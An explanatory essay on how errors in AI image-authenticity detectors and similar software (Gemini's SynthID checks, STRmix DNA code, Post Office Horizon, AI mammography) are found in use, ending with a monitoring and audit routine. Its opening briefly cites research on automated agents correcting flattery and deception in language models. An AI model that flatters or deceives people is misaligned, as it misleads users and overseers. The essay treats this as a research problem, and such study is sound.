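Their conclusion depends on the work including tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, and on there being no safe way to learn from failure. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing has corrected errors in most fields. Physicists, for example, once widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a very powerful AI system is safe, the system could cause a catastrophe before anyone discovers the mistake.

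There is less reason for concern where researchers can measure success directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents tried to correct known faults in language models, such as flattery and deception, and benchmarks chosen in advance determined whether each fix worked. The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop them. A benchmark can still omit something important, but an agent cannot pass it merely by persuading a reviewer.

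Authenticity verdicts meet the first condition only in part. People may consistently misjudge a convincing fake, but once they have agreed on what counts as fake, there is usually a definite answer. Verdicts meet the second condition even less, because a wrong one can do serious harm but rarely prevents the developer from correcting the detector afterwards. Real-world outcomes can provide labels that reviewers could not. Each ultrasound that follows a flagged ECG shows whether the flag was right, and a photographer's original may expose a fake months after a detector cleared it. If the developer adds such cases to the training data, the detector can learn from mistakes that no reviewer noticed. But a fake that nobody exposes either adds nothing to the next training set or is included in it as genuine.

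## How errors come to light in use

In everyday use nobody knows the right answers in advance, so people usually discover a wrong verdict only when something contradicts it, such as a second answer from the same tool, an original file, a calculation redone by hand, or a cancer that appears a year after a clear scan. People often discovered past failures by luck, but those cases show which contradictions an organisation can look for deliberately.

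### Three answers about one picture

In January 2026 Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong looking composed during her arrest. Less than an hour later, the White House posted a picture on X of the same scene, with Levy Armstrong in tears. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* describes what happened when the outlet's journalists asked Gemini to look for a SynthID watermark.

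Journalists at The Intercept uploaded the White House file, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's photograph. Gemini answered that Google's AI had probably generated or modified the first two, and that Noem's version seemed to be the original. The Intercept published a story based on those answers. Google then said it could not reproduce the result and asked the journalists to try again. This time Gemini did not mention SynthID, called the White House picture authentic, and described Levy Armstrong as stoic, which matched Noem's photograph but not the White House picture. Less than an hour later, Gemini said that, according to SynthID, Google's AI had not made the White House picture.

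Somebody had certainly altered the picture. Besides Noem's version, there was the account of Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the scene and said Levy Armstrong had not cried, and the White House openly called the picture a meme. But this evidence doesn't show whose software made the change. Gemini either reported a nonexistent watermark in its first answer or missed a real one in its third. The journalists had no other easy way to read the mark, and Google never explained the discrepancy. Its spokesperson kept asking for the exact wording of the first prompt, which The Intercept had not saved.

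Repeating the question before publication might have revealed the problem. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong result in 20% of attempts, at random. Two attempts will contradict each other 32% of the time. The chance of at least one contradiction rises to 48% with three attempts and 67% with five. Matching answers are much less informative, because a tool with a consistent fault will repeat the same mistake.

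The problem extends beyond Gemini. *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes tests with screenshots from misleading videos. For at least ten clips, Google's AI summaries failed to identify inauthentic content or contained other false claims. The summaries also changed when Full Fact repeated a search. Google could reproduce some of the errors and blamed the visual search results used to produce the summaries.

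### Paired files in the same chat

Schenk learned much more about Gemini's fault in July 2026 by using files whose origin was certain. Gemini generated a picture of a confused-looking robot, and Schenk photographed a confused-looking fact-checker. Each picture had a matching video. Schenk then opened four chats, uploaded one real and one AI-made file to each, and asked about the watermark after each upload. Two chats started with the real file and two with the AI-made one.

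In all four, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file when asked about the second. Colleagues got the same result with other files, and it happened even when the first file was a picture and the second a video. A journalist who checked ten videos in one chat would have received the first video's verdict for all ten.

Using both orders was important. If Schenk had always uploaded the real file first, the detector would have seemed to miss watermarks, and if the AI-made file had always come first, it would have seemed to raise false alarms. A tester who opened a new chat for every file, as a careful tester might, would probably have found nothing wrong.

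Each time, a graphic briefly appeared, indicating that Gemini was contacting a verification tool, but this did not guarantee that the answer applied to the file in question. Schenk suspects the fault lay in how Google had connected the detector to the chatbot, which is plausible because the answers about the first files were right. Even a perfectly measured error rate for the watermark reader would not have covered this fault.

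Google told Lead Stories on July 16 that it had released a fix worldwide, and the site's tests appeared to confirm it. Nobody has shown that the same fault caused the contradictions in January, although a mix-up between files would explain why Gemini described the wrong photograph.

### When the owner says the picture is real

On October 21, two weeks after the public launch that Kohli announced, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them said the images were not. Google updated the tool after the investigation.

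Full Fact was sensible to call the images "apparently real", since a politician may not know that an assistant used an AI editing tool, or may prefer not to admit it. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* describes a separate case, a picture shared by John Swinney, leader of the Scottish National Party. Agency photographs of the same event showed a darker billboard and clear writing on the signs. When Full Fact asked whether someone had used AI, the party did not answer directly. It said that it had edited the picture quickly because sunlight obscured the billboard, and that the people in it were "100% real", which could be true even if an AI tool did the editing.

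Google's update suggests the company found something to correct, but it does not prove all five flags were wrong. The original camera files and a record of the edits would be much better evidence than the posters' word.

A photographer can supply evidence that a verdict is wrong. In February, Berg (2026) complained to Google that SynthID wrongly flagged authentic photographs after editing in Adobe Lightroom Classic. The photographs came from RAW files, which hold the data from the camera's sensor before ordinary processing. Someone could test the claim by exporting a copy of a photograph after each editing step and checking each copy with SynthID. If the flag first appeared after a particular step, that step would be the likely cause.

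Berg's complaint is one photographer's account, and nothing shows that it concerned the same fault as Full Fact's report eight months later. But Berg's warning about the consequences is reasonable. If careful editing triggers false positives, platforms that filter by verdict could suppress professional journalism while letting unedited snapshots through.

News photographs can be difficult for other kinds of detector too. The head of the detection company ZeroGPT told the news-rating service NewsGuard that resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can all cause false positives, and that pictures from conflict zones often have several of these features. Another company, ScamAI, gives a general accuracy of 95.3% on its website and told NewsGuard that it could adjust its models for particular uses to reduce such errors. An average accuracy figure is a poor guide to performance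 on pictures with these features unless the test included many of them.

### A coding error in DNA software

Forensic laboratories have dealt with similar faults for longer. The program STRmix analyses samples containing DNA from several people and calculates a likelihood ratio for whether a suspect's DNA is in the mixture. A juror cannot check the result by looking at the sample.

STRmix's *Summary of miscodes*, a public list last updated in May 2024, covers fifteen coding faults that could change the likelihood ratio. An outside laboratory found the earliest by redoing calculations by hand. The best-known came to light in December 2014, when Queensland Health asked about a case. The developers issued a fix and told all their customers within a week.

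According to STRmix (2016), the fault could affect only mixtures that analysts had attributed to three or four people, and only under a rare combination of conditions. It could arise, for example, if the analyst assumed one contributor too many. The developers had thought the combination very unlikely and had not specifically tested it.

Forensic Science South Australia searched about 17,000 past calculations and found 15 in which correcting the fault weakened the evidence against the defendant. It reissued five statements. In the largest change, the reported lower limit for the ratio fell from about 12.6 million to 500,000. In one of the smallest, it fell from 2 to 1, which means no support. Some of the differences may be due to chance, because STRmix uses random sampling and its results vary slightly between runs.

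A test would have needed about 3,400 realistic calculations for a 95% chance of including at least one like those 15. Even then, it might have missed the fault, because a tester who mixes the DNA knows who contributed to it but not what ratio the program should give. The developers say that this fault never turned an inclusion into an exclusion, so a test that checked only whether the program included the right people would have missed it. Finding it required comparing the result with a second calculation.

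The developers' account gives no count for Queensland, where the problem surfaced. In a later list, they say that very few cases outside Queensland were affected, so the missing figure matters most. They also acknowledge that the fault's frequency depended on how each laboratory worked, so South Australia's low rate may not apply elsewhere.

Some other faults on the list would have been hard to find without knowing how the program worked. In some versions, every run that began between midnight and 1 a.m. used the same starting value for the random number generator. The developers had already fixed another fault, but it returned when they rewrote code for efficiency. A third could change the program's settings unexpectedly, but an analyst could notice this because the final report printed the value used.

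When a developer finds such a fault, it can measure the effect by rerunning old cases. STRmix's *Investigation into the effect on the LR due to miscode* (2020) compared the results of a faulty version and a corrected one on known mixtures. People who use an online detector usually cannot make this comparison, because they lose access to the old version when the company updates the service.

### Who gets to read the code

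Defendants have asked to see the code behind such programs, while developers have tried to keep it secret from competitors. Corey Pickett was charged over a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017, and prosecutors were using TrueAllele, a rival of STRmix, to link his DNA to the killing. Associated Press (2021) reported that a New Jersey appeals court granted his request for access to the code and sent the case back for a hearing on the evidence's reliability.

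In the opinion, published by New Jersey Courts, the judges rejected secrecy as a way to protect the company: "Hiding the source code is not the answer." They favoured a protective order, which lets the defence's experts read the code but not pass it on. They cited an earlier case in which the state's supreme court had ordered the maker of the Alcotest 7110 breathalyser to disclose its code. Independent reviewers had found significant errors in the code.

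New York City's experience also supports giving experts access to a program's code. The city's medical examiner used an in-house DNA program in more than 1,300 criminal cases before a defence expert could review its code in 2016. The expert found an undisclosed function that could drop data helpful to the defence.

Criminal Legal News' *Probabilistic Genotyping on Trial* accuses makers of widely used DNA programs of still resisting such reviews. STRmix (2021) disputes several statements about the program in briefs that supported Pickett, and the developers' 2016 statement says the program's published formulas and diagnostic output let users find errors. The hand recalculation supports that claim. But publishing a formula does not show whether the program follows it, and a fault that depends on the time of day is much easier to find in the code.

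Reading the code would reveal less about an AI classifier, because its rules for separating real from fake are in millions of trained weights that no reviewer can read like ordinary instructions. It could still expose faults in the surrounding software, such as a bug that returns the previous file's result. A court reviewing a watermark detector would also have to keep the secret key from forgers, and a protective order is well suited to that.

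### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In the Post Office scandal, people had to prove that a computer was wrong while their accuser controlled the records they needed. Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, recorded sales and cash in British post offices from 1999. If it showed a cash shortfall, the Post Office held the person running the branch responsible. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases involving Horizon data.

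Faults in the software could make it show shortfalls that did not exist. In 2015, a screen froze while someone in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording an £8,000 cash transfer. When they pressed the key again, the software recorded the transfer four times, leaving an apparent shortfall of £24,000.

Many branch operators believed they were the only ones having trouble. That changed as they found each other and the magazine *Computer Weekly* published seven of their stories in 2009. Eventually 555 of them sued the Post Office, and the litigation gave them access to Fujitsu's log of known errors. In December 2019, High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that faults had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust. In May 2024, Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

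English law had made the prosecutions easier. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished that requirement from 2000, leaving a common-law presumption that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it was not. Defendants could challenge the presumption, but the evidence they needed was often in logs they had never heard of.

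From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on reforming the presumption, which was still in force when the consultation closed. A party can rebut it, and courts can order the disclosure of records, but someone first has to know what to ask for.

The presumption that a machine was in order would not establish how accurate its authenticity verdicts are. A detector can work exactly as its developers intended and still miss 5% of fakes, so evidence of its error rates would still be needed.

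### Misses that take years to appear

A wrongly accused person usually knows something has gone wrong, but a patient with a missed cancer may feel well for months. Breast screening programmes therefore count *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of the final scheduled screening. These cases provide delayed ground truth about people whom the screening cleared.

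Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, used this measure in MASAI, the Swedish trial in which AI helped decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, and excluded 19 women from the analysis. These figures come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

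| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). Since the interval includes 1, the trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. It did show that AI was *non-inferior*, meaning not worse by more than a margin the researchers had set in advance. That margin was a 20% increase, or a ratio of 1.20, which is just above the top of the interval.

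The gain in sensitivity is statistically clearer but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. The published percentages imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. If some of the extra cancers would never have caused symptoms, finding them would raise sensitivity without preventing any harm. The interval cancer rate is a better test because extra detections improve it only if they include cancers that would otherwise have appeared before the next screening.

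The cancers that did appear also offer some reassurance. There were 75 invasive interval cancers with AI and 89 without, and 38 and 48 interval cancers, respectively, at the more advanced stage of T2 or above. Gommers and colleagues present these differences only as descriptive. Some interval cancers are also not mistakes, because the tumour grew after the scan. Random assignment deals with this fairly well, since such tumours should be about equally common in both groups.

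The last women joined in December 2022, but the paper did not appear until January 2026. A detector of fake images could change many times in those three years, so its users also need faster checks.

A newsroom can borrow part of the Swedish trial's design by choosing a random set of cleared pictures and reinvestigating them after six or twelve months, when originals or new witnesses may have turned up. It should follow up every picture in the set, whether or not anyone has complained. The results will be less complete than the trial's, because doctors eventually diagnose most serious cancers, whereas a good fake may never be exposed.

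### Why complaints mislead

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1,000 genuine pictures and misses 1,000 fakes in a year. If the people affected dispute one in five of those flags, but only one in 100 of the missed fakes ever comes to light, the error log will contain 200 false positives and 10 false negatives. Someone relying on the log alone would conclude that false positives were 20 times as common as false negatives, although the detector made the same number of each.

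Attempts to reduce complaints can then make the detector worse. If the developer raises the cutoff, it might halve the false positives but double the misses:

| | False positives | Missed fakes | All errors | Errors in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 200 + 10 = 210 |
| After the change | 500 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 100 + 20 = 120 |

The log shrinks by 43% while the number of errors rises by a quarter. The developer could correct for this by dividing each count by the share of errors that surfaces, but nobody knows that share for missed fakes. If it were 0.5% instead of 1%, the 10 logged misses in the first row would represent 2,000 missed fakes.

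People may object to correct verdicts, so an objection does not prove that the detector was wrong. If the detector also correctly flagged 10,000 fakes and 2% of the people who posted them objected, the developer would receive another 200 objections, and half of all objections would be unfounded.

Misses can stay hidden for a long time, as they did at Queensland's forensic laboratory, which had not fully tested samples whose DNA fell below a certain threshold. InDaily Queensland's *State rushes to deal with fallout from damning DNA report* (2022) explains that some of these samples could have produced partial or even complete profiles, and that staff had to retest thousands. Victims who learned that a sample had yielded nothing useful had no particular reason to suspect the laboratory. Guardian Australia traces the discovery of the problem to a newspaper's podcast series about the 2013 murder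 of Shandee Blackburn.

A false accusation may go undetected even when the accused person objects. *Dealing with DNA Evidence in the Courtroom* (Weathered, Wright and Chaseling, 2020) describes the case of Farah Jama, whom an Australian court convicted of rape at a venue he had never visited. The only evidence was his DNA, which had apparently contaminated the sample at the hospital. An official inquiry found that everyone involved considered the DNA so powerful that none of the usual safeguards worked until a few weeks before his appeal, when a diligent prosecutor took up the case and found the error.

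### A monitoring routine

An organisation that relies on a detector can look for errors without waiting for complaints. The easiest check is to repeat important queries in a new session, which is most useful for chatbots because their answers can vary. Any difference between the answers is a reason to stop using the tool for that item until someone finds the cause.

Paired controls take a little more effort. Before asking about a disputed picture, the reviewer runs the same check on one file that certainly has the watermark and one that certainly does not. A tool that always gives the same answer will get one of them wrong, and so would a tool with the fault that Schenk found. A tool that answers at random would pass one pair 25% of the time but three pairs in a row less than 2% of the time. Reviewers should vary the order and occasionally put the disputed picture first, since a fault may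 depend on position. Controls are usually easy cases, so passing them shows that the tool is working, but it may still be wrong about a badly compressed picture.

Random audits can find errors that nobody has noticed. The organisation takes a random sample of past verdicts and checks each one against originals, witness accounts or other outside evidence. If 1% of the verdicts are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. If outside evidence settles only 60% of cases, the auditor has to start with about 500 to settle 300. The unsettled cases may well include the best fakes, so the audit will probably understate how many fakes the AI missed.

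A random sample of 300 cleared pictures is too small when fakes are rare. In the earlier newsroom example, with 1% fakes and a detector that catches 95% of them, only about one cleared picture in 2,000 is fake, so such a sample would have a 14% chance of including one. Sampling more heavily from riskier sources makes sense. If 8% of the pictures from anonymous accounts are fake, a sample of about 680 cleared pictures from those accounts would have a 95% chance of including at least one fake. The newsroom has to report the result for that group separately, because it does not apply to agency photographs.

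A detector's performance can also *drift*, gradually or suddenly, because the detector changes or the fakes do. To check for this, the organisation can run the detector on a private set of real and fake files every month and after every known update. If a conventional classifier's score for one of these files changes, the company has altered something, even if it didn't announce it. The set should include any file that once caused an error, since old faults can return, as one did in STRmix. It also needs new fakes, and planted tests can show whether the whole process still catches them.

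Files used to test a system must stay private because published answers can make the system look better than it is. When Full Fact retested chatbots, some answers changed after it had published fact-checks of the same claims. Grok and one Gemini model later used Full Fact's articles to answer correctly about AI-made pictures of Earth, while two other Gemini models were still wrong. Grok also corrected a false claim about New York mayor Zohran Mamdani but then wrongly said that he was not the mayor. A rising score on well-known fakes may therefore mean only that the chatbot has found the fact-checks.

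Counting the flags each week is an easy but limited way to check for drift. In the same newsroom, 1,000 pictures should produce about 29 flags, though the number will usually vary between 19 and 40 by chance. If the false-positive rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the average would rise to 49, which staff would notice. If the detector started missing half the fakes, the average would fall only to 25, which is within the usual range. The flag count is a reasonable way to detect a rise in false positives, but a newsroom needs to test the detector on known fakes to notice a rise in misses.

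People whose work is flagged also need a way to appeal. Whoever handles the appeal should ask for outside evidence, such as the RAW file or other photographs from the same event, because running the same detector again will often produce the same error. They also need the authority to reverse the verdict quickly, since a news photograph loses much of its value within a day. The share of appeals that succeed can help identify a type of picture that the detector misjudges, but it is not an error rate.

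Finding errors in use depends on stored logs. For each verdict, the organisation should keep the exact file, the question as typed, the time, the tool and its version if known, the full answer with any score, the order of files in the session, and the reviewer's decision. A screenshot of the answer is not enough, as The Intercept found when Google asked for the prompt. The exact file is needed because a copy saved from a messaging app may no longer contain the same signal. The organisation should add any later evidence about whether the item was real to the same record.

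Good logs also let people look for other errors with the same cause. Wuth reports in *Scandal-hit DNA laboratory audits hundreds of cases* that a Queensland scientist noticed a typing error in a DNA statement while giving evidence in court. The laboratory began reviewing almost 1,000 statements and found mistakes, such as wrong dates or case numbers, in 10% to 15% of the first 300. A newsroom that learned of Gemini's fault in July could have done the same, but only if its records showed which earlier checks had followed another in the same chat.
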